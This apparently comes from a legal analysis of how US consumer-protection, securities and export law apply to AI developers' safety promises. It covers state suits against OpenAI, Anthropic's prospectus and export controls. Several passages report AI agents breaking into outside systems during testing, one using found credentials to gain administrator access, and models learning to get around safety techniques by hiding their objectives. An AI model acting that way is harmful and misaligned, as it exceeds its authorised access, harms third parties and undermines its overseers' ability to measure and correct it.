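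The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed against OpenAI on 1 June, challenges both vague safety promises and ones a court can check. A judge could easily call OpenAI's description of safety as "core to our mission" puffery. The company's message to parents that ChatGPT helps "keep teens safe by default" is a better target, because a court can look at what the default settings did. The allegation that OpenAI falsely claimed "adequate safety testing" falls between the two. OpenAI did test its models, so the state has to show what people would have understood by "adequate".

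Safety promises that include a specific number can also be hard to enforce. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. Florida's complaint alleges that the team got 1 to 2 per cent, mostly on the oldest chips, but that figure may not be a share of the same total or cover the same period. The state would also need to persuade a court that a research budget affects anyone's decision to use a chatbot.

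This gives developers an unwelcome incentive to make vague promises. In the example above, the precise sentence exposed the developer to a penalty of up to $500 million, while a competitor that said only that it "takes safety seriously" risked almost nothing. A careful lawyer would advise the first company to write like the second. The lawyer might also add a line reserving the right to depart from the framework at any time, which would make it hard to show that the company broke it. The public would then learn less about testing, and other companies would have less of a standard to match.

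Enforcing safety promises may discourage AI companies from making specific ones, but it is uncertain how strongly. Privacy policies grew longer and vaguer after the FTC began enforcing them, though companies also had other reasons to change them. Large business customers can ask for specific commitments in their contracts, and a company that promises nothing can still face unfairness and negligence claims. A law that requires developers to publish their frameworks, as California's does, also prevents them from staying silent. Without such a law, suits over broken promises will probably do more to make companies' statements accurate than to make companies careful.

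The outside audits in the White House Accord could become enforceable in the same indirect way. If a company falsely advertised that an auditor had approved its controls, a state could act on that claim.

### Florida's suit

Florida sued five OpenAI entities and their chief executive, Sam Altman, in state court in Highlands County. Three of the ten counts are for unfair, unconscionable and deceptive practices under the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. A fourth uses the same act to enforce the standards of a federal children's privacy law. The other six are mostly for negligence, product liability and fraud, and include one for public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with public health or safety. The case therefore doesn't depend entirely on OpenAI's promises.

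The testing allegations concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. The complaint says the company brought the launch forward to beat Google by a day and evaluated the model for one week, although proper testing needed months. Altman allegedly overruled safety staff who asked for more time. Much of this comes from press reports, and the state will need witnesses or documents to prove it. But the complaint also alleges that OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework called for extensive evaluation. That allegation is the most useful one for enforcing safety frameworks, because the state can compare a published document with what the company did.

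Florida also alleges that OpenAI's conduct was unfair under both the state's own test and the narrower modern federal one. Florida courts have long called a practice unfair if it offends public policy and is immoral, oppressive or substantially injurious to consumers, and the complaint uses that wording.

In its lawsuit against OpenAI, Florida seeks penalties, damages, a ban on collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent, and an order barring the company from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks. On 28 September, the state filed a motion for a temporary injunction, which would apply while the case continues (Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026)). The motion asks the court to bar OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's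 *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*.

The second request would turn a law about misleading customers into something close to a permit requirement for research. A court might well refuse it, because OpenAI develops its models mostly outside Florida and a ban on development goes far beyond correcting what the company told Floridians. A narrower order about ChatGPT's safeguards for teenagers would fit the statute much better.

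Florida's complaint against OpenAI disclaims any federal claim, though it cites federal privacy rules as evidence of what is unfair. That drafting helped the state in September, when a federal judge sent the case back to state court, as Dickerson (2026) reports in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. In *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the privacy group EPIC cites the suit to support its view that no law has an exemption for AI.

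### The suits of October and November 2026

On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims for a harmful product, and a second is that it collected children's data without proper consent. The complaints share lawyers and long identical passages. They cite the research pledge, OpenAI's non-profit origins and the age rating it claimed for its app as supposed evidence of a deceptive public image.

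All eight states rely on their consumer protection statutes, and Montana also relies on its privacy law. They want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging It Misled the Public About ChatGPT’s Safety* (Nagle, 2026) summarises the allegation as concealing risks to public safety, which is broader than harm to users. Idaho's complaint even refers to "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", as quoted in Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). A jury will understand a teenager's conversations more easily than a threat of that kind.

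The states could have sued together, but Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, explained that suing separately lets each state use its own consumer fraud act (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). Nebraska's attorney general wanted a Nebraska jury to judge harm to Nebraskans. Kansas attorney general Kris Kobach said it would be "foolish" to wait for Congress, where more than 150 bills had been submitted and most had not reached a committee vote.

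Separate suits are also harder to stop. OpenAI would have to win or settle all eight, and if a new attorney general dropped one, the other seven would continue. Bird described the group as bipartisan, so the cases do not all depend on one party.

They also rely partly on private money. In April, Steven Blankinship, Iowa's chief deputy attorney general, asked for approval to hire the law firm Kibler Fowler & Cave to investigate OpenAI on contingency, meaning the firm would be paid only if the state recovers money. This arrangement helps a small office take on a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. But it gives the firm a reason to prefer a large payment over a detailed set of safeguards.

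Texas also sued OpenAI and Altman later in October over harmful advice and a chatbot it calls addictive to children (Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). In November, Oregon asked for stronger safeguards and at least $2 billion in damages, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026).

California's suit against OpenAI covers the development of models as well as the chatbot (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 16 November 2026). It accuses the company of deceptive safety claims and calls it a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). A nuisance claim does not require the victims to be customers, so it suits risks to the public better than a deception claim does. Courts disagree about how far nuisance law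 extends. Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson in 2021, holding that nuisance law did not cover the marketing of a product.

OpenAI replied mainly by describing what ChatGPT does now. It says the chatbot is for people aged 13 and over, under-18s need a parent's permission, and the version for teenagers reduces exposure to self-harm, violence and sexual content. It also says teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Its spokesperson called for rules that cover the whole industry and "not just one company".

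OpenAI introduced the teenage version in August, and the states' examples may all predate it. New safeguards could persuade a judge that an injunction is unnecessary, but they don't defeat a claim for penalties over what OpenAI told parents earlier, just as deleting the sentence in the example did not undo the summer's sales. An average of 15 minutes is also weak evidence about the heaviest users, whom the suits describe.

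The companies and the states may settle before any court decides these points. In August Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram, ending claims by nearly every state. If a settlement is entered as a court judgment, its promises bind the company far more strongly than a safety framework does, because the company needs a judge's permission to change them and risks contempt if it breaks them.

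### Iowa's count on testing agents

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during internal testing. Fifteen Republican attorneys general, led by Iowa's, wrote to OpenAI in August. According to the Iowa Attorney General, they told the company to preserve documents, protect whistleblowers, and stop the tests that led to the break-in until it could show that it could run them safely. Alabama then issued a subpoena. Iowa's complaint in October included a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

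This count may be the most important for AI safety in the eight suits, and it is also one of the most difficult. Iowa's consumer fraud statute covers practices connected with the sale or advertisement of merchandise. The agents were in a test and nobody had bought them, so Iowa needs to link the test to something OpenAI sells.

One possible link is OpenAI's own publicity. MLex (2026) reports that Vivian Dong of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology suggested treating the company's blog posts about safety as brand messaging and comparing them with what it did. Alan Raul, who leads the Future of Privacy Forum, thought it a "stretch" to apply consumer law to a noncommercial test that did not affect consumers directly, and said a wise judge would not accept the argument. A Hugging Face manager said the intruder had read no user records.

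Raul's objection is strong against a claim of consumer injury but weaker against a claim of deception, where the state has to show that the company misdescribed its practices but not that anyone lost data. Daniel Wilf-Townsend of Georgetown University told MLex that these statutes are most flexible in the hands of attorneys general, who don't have to base a case on one injured customer. He also warned that specific AI laws are still needed despite this flexibility. If Iowa loses this count, there will still be a legal gap for dangerous tests that injure no customer, and negligence law does not fill it either.

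OpenAI says it is reviewing what it calls "misaligned models" and has found nothing close to the July incident.

### The FTC's record

The FTC enforces the same kind of law as the states but has used it on smaller targets. In September 2024 it announced five AI cases together, including one against DoNotPay and one against Rytr, which makes an AI writing tool. DoNotPay had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. The agency finalised the DoNotPay order in February 2025, after Trump had taken office, but set aside the Rytr order that December.

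The legal reason for the different outcomes is that DoNotPay made false claims about its own product, while the case against Rytr rested on what its customers might do with the tool. Since the change of administration, the FTC has also acted against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate. The agency said independent testing found 53 per cent accuracy on general writing. A developer that lied about its safety tests would resemble DoNotPay and Workado, so the Rytr reversal alone does not suggest that the agency would ignore such a lie. The reversal is a worse sign for unfairness cases against companies whose models help other people do harm.

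But since *Trump v. Slaughter* the president has far more say over which cases the FTC brings. The AI Action Plan directed the agency to review its existing orders and investigations for anything that unduly burdens AI innovation. Section 5 lets the FTC reopen its own administrative orders when it decides that the public interest requires it. The agency has also done this outside AI, setting aside two merger orders in July 2025 that had kept oil executives off company boards. Federal court orders are harder to withdraw because a judge has to approve the change.

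In September 2025 the FTC also ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children. It did so under its power to study an industry. The companies have to answer, but the agency doesn't have to sue anyone over what it learns.

### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

Two attorneys general obtained safety conditions from OpenAI without suing it. OpenAI began as a charity, and state law makes attorneys general responsible for ensuring that charities use their assets for their stated purposes. When OpenAI wanted to give investors ordinary shares in its business in 2025, it needed to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where it was incorporated, and California, where it operates. On 28 October 2025, Delaware's Kathy Jennings issued a statement of no objection, and California's Rob Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding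 with the company.

The business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter states a public purpose alongside profit. The main conditions on safety were:

- The non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security questions, directors must consider only the company's mission, leaving out shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's safety committee can order the company to reduce a risk, and can stop a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
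- The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board.

OpenAI also agreed to keep working on risks to teenagers and to notify the attorneys general of major changes to its governance.

On paper, these conditions are much stronger than the White House Accord. They count as durable because the company cannot drop them alone and the president has no role in them. Some also appear in corporate documents, which directors have a legal duty to follow. If OpenAI abandoned its mission, an attorney general could still go to court under charity law, which long predates the agreements.

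The conditions on OpenAI are weaker in practice than they look. The committee can stop a release but has no duty to, so a court would have little to enforce if the committee approved a model that later proved dangerous. The word "mission" is broad enough for OpenAI to argue that releasing a model quickly benefits humanity. Ordinary users cannot sue to enforce the conditions. Shareholders can in some circumstances, but most of them gain from faster releases.

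The attorneys general can also agree to loosen the terms without a legislative vote, and their successors may care less about a bargain they didn't make. Negotiated conditions like these are easier to change than a statute, though harder for a company to escape than its own framework. They have not replaced enforcement in California, which sued OpenAI just over a year after signing the memorandum.

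## Securities law and what listed AI companies must tell investors

While consumer protection law covers what a company tells its customers, securities law covers what it tells investors. Securities law requires the company to be truthful and complete about what matters to investors, but it does not require the company to be safe. A developer that skipped every safety test would comply if it said so plainly in its filings, though investors might then be less willing to buy its shares.

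After the stock market crash of 1929, Congress chose to regulate what companies tell investors. Some states let officials block share sales they thought unsound, but the federal statutes of 1933 and 1934 let a company sell a poor investment as long as it describes it honestly. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces these statutes, and the law firm Carlton Fields' note *SEC Rearranges Score for Declaring Registrations Effective* stresses that the agency does not judge an offering's merits. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has approved or disapproved the shares.

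The duty covers material facts, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably think important. For an event that may not happen, courts weigh both its probability and its size. The AI agent that broke into a hospital group's billing system cost the group $5 million. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16,956 million, so the hospital group's loss would equal 0.03 per cent of it. That amount alone is immaterial, but the incident could become material if it suggested that customers would leave or regulators would step in.

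### Statutes, regulations and guidance

| Layer | Example | What it does | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 | Lets buyers sue over a false or incomplete registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public | Congress |
| Statute | Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 | Bans deception that breaks SEC rules | Congress |
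| Regulation | Rule 10b-5 | Says what counts as deception in buying or selling securities | The SEC, by notice and comment, or Congress |
| Regulation | Item 105 of Regulation S-K | Makes companies describe the main risks of investing in them | The same |
| Regulation | Item 1.05 of Form 8-K | Makes listed companies report a material cyber incident within four business days of deciding it is material | The same |
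| Guidance | SEC policy statements and staff bulletins | Explain how the SEC or its staff will apply the rules | The SEC or its staff, at once |

Section 10(b) forbids only what the SEC's rules forbid, so if the SEC repealed Rule 10b-5, which dates from 1942, private fraud suits would lose most of their basis. Repeal is unlikely because the SEC would have to justify it in court. Even after a repeal, a separate criminal statute on securities fraud would remain.

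A federal judge inferred investors' right to sue under Rule 10b-5 in 1946, although neither the statute nor the rule mentions it. The Supreme Court later accepted the right but has since narrowed it several times. Congress expressly provided the right to sue under section 11. Investors can use both rights to enforce the duty to be truthful without relying on the SEC, whose members the president can now probably dismiss.

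The cyber incident rule fits AI poorly because it covers only intrusions that endanger the reporting company's own systems or the information in them. The theft of a model's weights would count if it were material. A break-in by the company's AI agent into someone else's systems generally would not, although the victim might have to report it if the victim were a listed company. The developer may still need to update the risk factors in its next quarterly report.

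### Which frontier developers are listed

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have been listed for years. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, listed in June 2026 with a $75 billion offering (Law360's *Gibson Dunn, Davis Polk Launch SpaceX's Record $75B IPO*). Anthropic listed in November.

OpenAI is the main exception. It said in June that it had confidentially filed a draft registration statement but had not decided on timing, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Nobody can sue under section 11 over a draft under which no shares have been sold. Rule 10b-5 applies when a private company sells shares to venture capital funds or its own staff. But an unlisted company does not have to publish risk factors, quarterly accounts or incident reports, so the public learns only what the company chooses to release.

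Being listed also matters less for a conglomerate, because an accident that would be material at a company focused on AI can be immaterial there. A serious failure of a Claude model could threaten most of Anthropic's business, while an equally serious failure of Gemini might be minor relative to Alphabet's advertising revenue.

### The Anthropic prospectus

Anthropic filed its registration statement on 26 October 2026 and amended it a week later. It went public on 19 November, offering 980 million shares at $83 each, about $81 billion in total. The prospectus, the part of the registration statement that goes to buyers, has 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). The risk factors run to 69,800 words, more than four times the length of Meta's when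 it went public (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

Many of these disclosures are ordinary, but some have no precedent in a share offering. Anthropic told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) also quotes passages about safety research. In them, Anthropic says its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". Its models also do a growing share of its safety research, which a misaligned model could undermine. Anthropic also warns that no single insurer, and perhaps not the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic accident.

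Anthropic also disclosed that, during cybersecurity evaluations, four of its models got into real systems belonging to other organisations without permission. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal information (Mills). Anthropic said it had found no sign that the models were pursuing goals of their own or trying to evade oversight.

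Case law gives companies a strong reason to mention such incidents. Facebook had warned investors that outsiders might misuse its data when Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had already done so. In a 2023 ruling on a suit against Facebook, the federal appeals court for the western states held that presenting a risk as hypothetical can mislead investors if it has already come true. The Supreme Court took the case and then dismissed it without a decision. If Anthropic had warned that its models *might* enter other people's systems without mentioning the four that had, it would have invited the same claim.

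Mills calls the result unusually candid. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading by a commentator who follows AI safety, finds that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment mostly as a routine problem and plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Both have a point, because Item 105 requires a company to describe its risks but not to quantify them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent, but a company can use the word "could" for a risk that large as well as for a one-in-a-million risk.

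Anthropic also presents its caution as a risk to shareholders. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that the company lists its position on AI safety among the factors that could lead to "disproportionate regulatory action".

The most useful safety disclosure came in the amendment of 2 November, where Anthropic added that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" (Rijo). Outsiders would want to know this whether or not they own shares. The prospect of section 11 liability gave Anthropic and its bankers a reason to disclose it there before the sale.

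### Freedom to change the safety framework

Securities law does not hold Anthropic to the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that was in force when it sold the shares. Anthropic describes the policy as a voluntary framework, and it brought three new versions into force between 29 April and 8 July 2026, each with a marked-up comparison. The latest is *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Liability under Section 11 depends on whether the registration statement was accurate on the day it took effect, so a later change to the policy does not make the statement false. An investor would need to show that Anthropic had already decided on the change and had not disclosed it.

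Even then, the investor might have lost nothing. Until February, Anthropic had promised a pause that would have stopped deployment as well as development, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, and would have cost a great deal of revenue. If Anthropic had been listed when it dropped the promise, its shares might well have risen, and shareholders cannot claim damages for a gain. Securities law protects a safety promise best when breaking it would lose shareholders money, but many safety promises are so expensive to keep that breaking them might not.

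### Section 11 and the price of a false prospectus

Under section 11, buyers can sue if the registration statement contained a material falsehood or left out a material fact it needed. They do not have to prove that the company lied or was careless. Directors, the officers who signed and the underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) are also liable unless they can show they investigated reasonably. So each of Anthropic's 22 underwriters, led by Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, had its own reason to question what the company said about safety.

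Damages are the price the investor paid, capped at the offer price, minus what the share was worth when the suit began, or minus the sale price if the investor had already sold. The shares stood at $119.68 in early December, about 44 per cent above the offer price, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026).

| Investor | Paid | Value at suit, or sale price | Most that section 11 allows per share |
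|---|---|---|---|
| Bought in the offering and still holds | $83 | $60 | $23 |
| Bought later on Nasdaq and still holds | $110 | $60 | $23 |
| Bought in the offering and sold before the suit | $83 | $80 | $3 |
| Bought in the offering and still holds | $83 | $119.68 | Nothing |
| Bought later on Nasdaq and still holds | $119.68 | $90 | Nothing |

At $60 a share, Anthropic would owe at most $22.5 billion for the whole offering (980 million × $23). It could reduce that by proving that something else pushed the price down. If it showed that a general sell-off in AI shares caused $15 of the fall, it would owe $8 a share, or $7.8 billion.

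At the early December price, nobody who has kept their shares has a claim, however misleading the prospectus proves to be. That could change with the price, since buyers can generally sue within one year of discovering the falsehood and at most three years after the offering. But in 2023 the Supreme Court held that they must also prove that their shares were registered under the statement they are challenging. That is much harder once employees and early investors start selling unregistered shares on the same exchange.

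In 1995 Congress created a safe harbour that protects a company's forecasts if it attaches meaningful warnings or if the plaintiff can't prove it knew they were false. Congress excluded initial public offerings. The usual justification is that buyers can't check a new company's forecasts against past public reports. The safe harbour therefore doesn't protect Anthropic's statement about "imminently" meeting its threshold, though it could protect a similar forecast in the company's next quarterly report. Judges have developed a narrower protection for forecasts with specific warnings, which does apply to initial public offerings. Risk factors run to 69,800 words partly because each extra warning is easy to add and may defeat a claim.

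Investors have a harder time suing over a statement of opinion than over a statement of fact. Under the Supreme Court's *Omnicare* decision (2015), a developer that writes "we believe our safeguards are adequate" is liable if it did not believe this or left out facts that undercut the basis for the belief. It would risk liability if its own safety team had told it the safeguards were inadequate. Ortutay quotes the prospectus as calling Anthropic "a deeply values-driven organization", which is far too vague to support a suit.

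### Fraud suits under Rule 10b-5

Rule 10b-5 covers a company's public statements at any time, including blog posts and interviews. The investor in the last row of the table, who lost $29.68 a share, could sue under it. That investor would have to prove that the company made a false statement knowingly or recklessly and that the statement caused the loss. The complaint must include facts that strongly suggest intent, and the company normally doesn't have to hand over internal documents until a judge has decided whether the complaint is good enough. People suing over safety testing would find it very hard to gather those facts without a whistleblower, because most testing happens in private.

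In January 2025 a federal judge in New York let section 11 claims over AI proceed against GigaCloud, an online marketplace for bulky goods whose prospectus said it used AI in its logistics. The judge dismissed the fraud claims because the plaintiffs had not shown intent, which section 11 does not require.

A safety framework could support a fraud suit even though it is not written for investors. In 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds, a software company that Russian hackers had used to reach its customers. A judge threw out most of the case in 2024 but kept the claim that a security statement on the company's website, which investors could read, described controls SolarWinds did not have. A developer that published a framework and ignored it would be in a similar position. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, before it reached trial, but private plaintiffs can still cite the 2024 ruling.

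Shareholder suits over concealed problems can be expensive. In 2024, Alphabet agreed to pay $350 million to shareholders who said it had hidden a privacy flaw in its social network, Google+. As of early December 2026, no shareholder suit against Anthropic was publicly known.

### The SEC's cases on exaggerated AI claims

The SEC's best-known AI cases concern companies that exaggerated what their technology could do, which lawyers call AI washing. In March 2024 two small investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 over claims about their use of AI. In January 2025 Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for drive-through restaurants, accepted an order without a fine after overstating how well the system worked without human help. Fraud law also covers private companies. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder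 of the unlisted shopping app Nate, with raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed purchases that were largely made by hand by contract workers.

These cases were easy to investigate because somebody could check whether the software did the job. None of them involved a frontier developer or a claim about safety. Overstating the results of a safety test would break the same rule, but the SEC would have to show that investors cared about the test, and a developer would reply that investors cared about revenue.

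### What the SEC has changed since 2025

On 17 September 2025 the SEC voted 3 to 1 to stop treating mandatory arbitration clauses as an obstacle to going public (Morgan Lewis' *SEC Issues Policy Statement Permitting Arbitration Clauses in Registration Statements* (2025)). Such a clause sends shareholders' claims to a private arbitrator instead of a court and usually bans class actions, in which one suit covers everyone with the same claim. The SEC had previously discouraged these clauses by withholding the cooperation companies need to time an offering.

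A class action is often the only practical way for a small investor to recover anything. An investor who lost $23 on each of 100 Anthropic shares could claim $2,300, which would not pay for an expert witness. Caroline Crenshaw, then the only Democrat on the commission, dissented on these grounds and accused the commission of stacking the deck against small investors (Carlton Fields).

SpaceX used the new freedom in its offering, which sends shareholder disputes to arbitration and a Texas business court and prohibits class actions (Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily*). Lawyers told Law360 that somebody will certainly challenge this in court, and that SpaceX could face an impractical number of separate arbitrations. Anthropic is a Delaware company, and Delaware law effectively rules out such clauses by requiring that shareholders can sue in at least one Delaware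 court (Mondaq's *SEC Issues Policy Statement on Mandatory Arbitration Provisions*). The SEC took no position on whether the Federal Arbitration Act, which favours arbitration, displaces state laws like Delaware's. If a court decided that it does, Anthropic's shareholders would lose that protection without any change to Delaware law.

If a later commission withdrew the policy statement, the clause would stay in SpaceX's corporate documents. A company that went public while the policy was in force can keep the benefit after the policy is withdrawn.

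SEC staff have also made it easier for companies to keep shareholders' proposals off the ballot, in two steps that did not need public comment. In February 2025 they replaced a 2021 bulletin that had favoured proposals on broad social questions, including requests for reports on AI risks. In November they said they would stop ruling on most disputes over such proposals for the coming season, leaving companies largely to decide for themselves.

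Changes to the regulations take longer. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chair, began a review of Regulation S-K in January 2026 by inviting comments. Cutting back the risk factor rule would require a formal proposal, and companies would still be liable under section 11 for falsehoods in whatever they continued to publish. But section 11 also covers the omission of facts that a company was required to state, and the regulations set many of those requirements. A shorter rule would therefore reduce the omissions that section 11 covers, even if Congress left the statute unchanged.

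### Investors recover and bystanders do not

If an Anthropic model caused $10 billion of harm to people who owned no shares and the share price soon recovered, shareholders would have little to claim. The people harmed could not use securities law and would have to sue for negligence or product liability. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the company says little about the risks to everyone else and argues that AI needs a second prospectus to cover them. No securities statute requires one, and the SEC would probably need new powers from Congress to mandate it.

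Delaware company law comes a little closer to requiring safety. Since 1996 its courts have held that directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's main risks. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court applied this to an ice cream maker whose board had no system for overseeing food safety before a fatal listeria outbreak. Boeing's directors settled a similar suit over the 737 MAX crashes for $237.5 million, which insurers paid to the company. Judges created this duty, and neither the president nor a company can remove it. But directors who receive safety reports and then make a bad decision will normally avoid liability, because the duty is to monitor risks.

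Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors must also balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company materially affects and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. Under Delaware law, members of the public cannot enforce this duty; only shareholders who together own at least 2 per cent of the company can. If the company is listed, the threshold is $20 million of its shares where that is less, or about 167,000 shares at the early December price.

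## Export law, a lasting statute with rules that change quickly

Securities law lets a company do almost anything it describes honestly, but export law can stop it from sending a chip or a model abroad. People who break export law on purpose can go to prison. The statute has no expiry date, though the rules that define what it covers can change overnight.

### The Export Control Reform Act

Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018 as part of that year's defence bill. Its predecessor had lapsed in 2001, and for most of the years in between, presidents kept the export rules in force by renewing a declaration of national emergency. The new Act is permanent, unlike the Defense Production Act, which Congress has to keep renewing.

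The Act authorises the president to regulate exports of technology and other items, along with certain high-risk activities of Americans, and directs the president to act mainly through the Commerce Department (GAO, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026). The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations. These contain the Commerce Control List, which gives every sensitive item a code. Code 3A090 covers advanced AI chips, and 4A090 covers computers that contain them.

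A developer that wants to send something abroad has to work through four questions:

1. **Is it already public?** Published material, including model weights that anyone can download, is outside the regulations.
2. **Is it on the list?** If so, its code shows which countries need a licence.
3. **Who will get it, and for what?** Some foreign organisations are on an Entity List and need a licence even for ordinary goods. Weapons uses have their own restrictions.
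4. **Does an exception apply?** If none does, the developer has to apply to BIS, which may have announced that it will presume against applications of that type.

Emailing a file abroad counts as an export, and so does letting someone abroad download it. Showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's country, which lawyers call a deemed export. A chip company in California may need a licence before a newly hired Chinese engineer can see certain designs, unless the engineer has a green card. The department left deemed exports out of the main licence requirement in its 2022 and 2023 rules on advanced chips, so the deemed export rule has constrained AI companies less than one might expect.

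Using a model over the internet is usually not an export, so customers abroad can generally query a closed model without its developer needing a licence. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's alert, BIS has long held that a company is not exporting software if it keeps the software on an American server and foreign users can run it but not download it.

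### Penalties

A wilful violation is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. The government can impose a civil penalty without proving intent, up to the greater of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. A company that shipped $40 million of servers without a required licence could owe $80 million even if it had misread the list.

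BIS can also take away a company's right to export, which could cost a developer building data centres on three continents more than the fine.

Only the federal government can impose these penalties. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can't enforce export law, so an administration can in effect suspend a rule by not enforcing it.

### Rules without notice or review

The Administrative Procedure Act's two main protections against a sudden repeal, notice and comment and court review, don't cover export rules. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) exempts the Commerce Department's work under the export statute from both, except for penalty hearings. Courts can probably still hear constitutional claims, or claims that the department exceeded its authority under the statute, but a challenger can't win just by arguing that a reversal is unreasonable. The department must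 notify two congressional committees before it amends the regulations, but neither committee can block the change.

This is reasonable, because if companies learned in March that a chip would need a licence from June, they would ship as many as they could in April and May.

The U.S. Code also lets the department require a single company to get a licence by notifying it individually, without issuing a regulation. It did this to Nvidia in April 2025 over the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to stay within the existing limits. In July the government said it would grant the licences after all.

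The department can suspend a published rule as part of a trade negotiation, as it did with the Affiliates Rule. The rule took effect on 29 September 2025 and extended the Entity List to any company at least half owned by listed organisations. Six weeks later the department suspended it for a year under a trade deal with China, according to International Trade Insights (2025). When the year ran out, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed the rule's return to 10 January 2027, citing the exemption from notice and comment. The rule will return automatically unless the department acts again.

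### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before it left office. The rule created a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and the non-public weights of certain models, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025).

The control on model weights had no precedent. It had its own export control code, 4E091, and applied to closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* describes two provisions meant to prevent evasion. One extended American control to some weights produced abroad. The other was a warning to American cloud providers to be careful when they trained an advanced model for the US subsidiary of a foreign company and then handed over the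 weights.

Under the rule, developers couldn't send such weights to arms-embargoed countries, including China and Russia. Elsewhere, only companies based in a small group of close allies could store them, and only in data centres that met strict cyber and physical security standards (Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*).

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of this. Nvidia and others objected (Nextgov/FCW, *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls*, 2025). On 13 May, the department announced in a press release that it was rescinding the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it.

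A press release can't repeal a regulation, even an export regulation. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the GAO what legal effect the press release had. The department told the GAO that it had only begun the repeal process and that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. In May 2026 the GAO concluded that the rule was still legally in effect, and that the blanket refusal to enforce it was itself a rule, which the department should have sent to Congress before it took effect. The GAO reasoned that an agency can pursue some offenders before others without changing anyone's duties, but the department had told every exporter that the duties no longer applied.

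The GAO can't give agencies orders, and the department still didn't enforce the rule. The department had sent a replacement to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrawn it two weeks later (Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026)).

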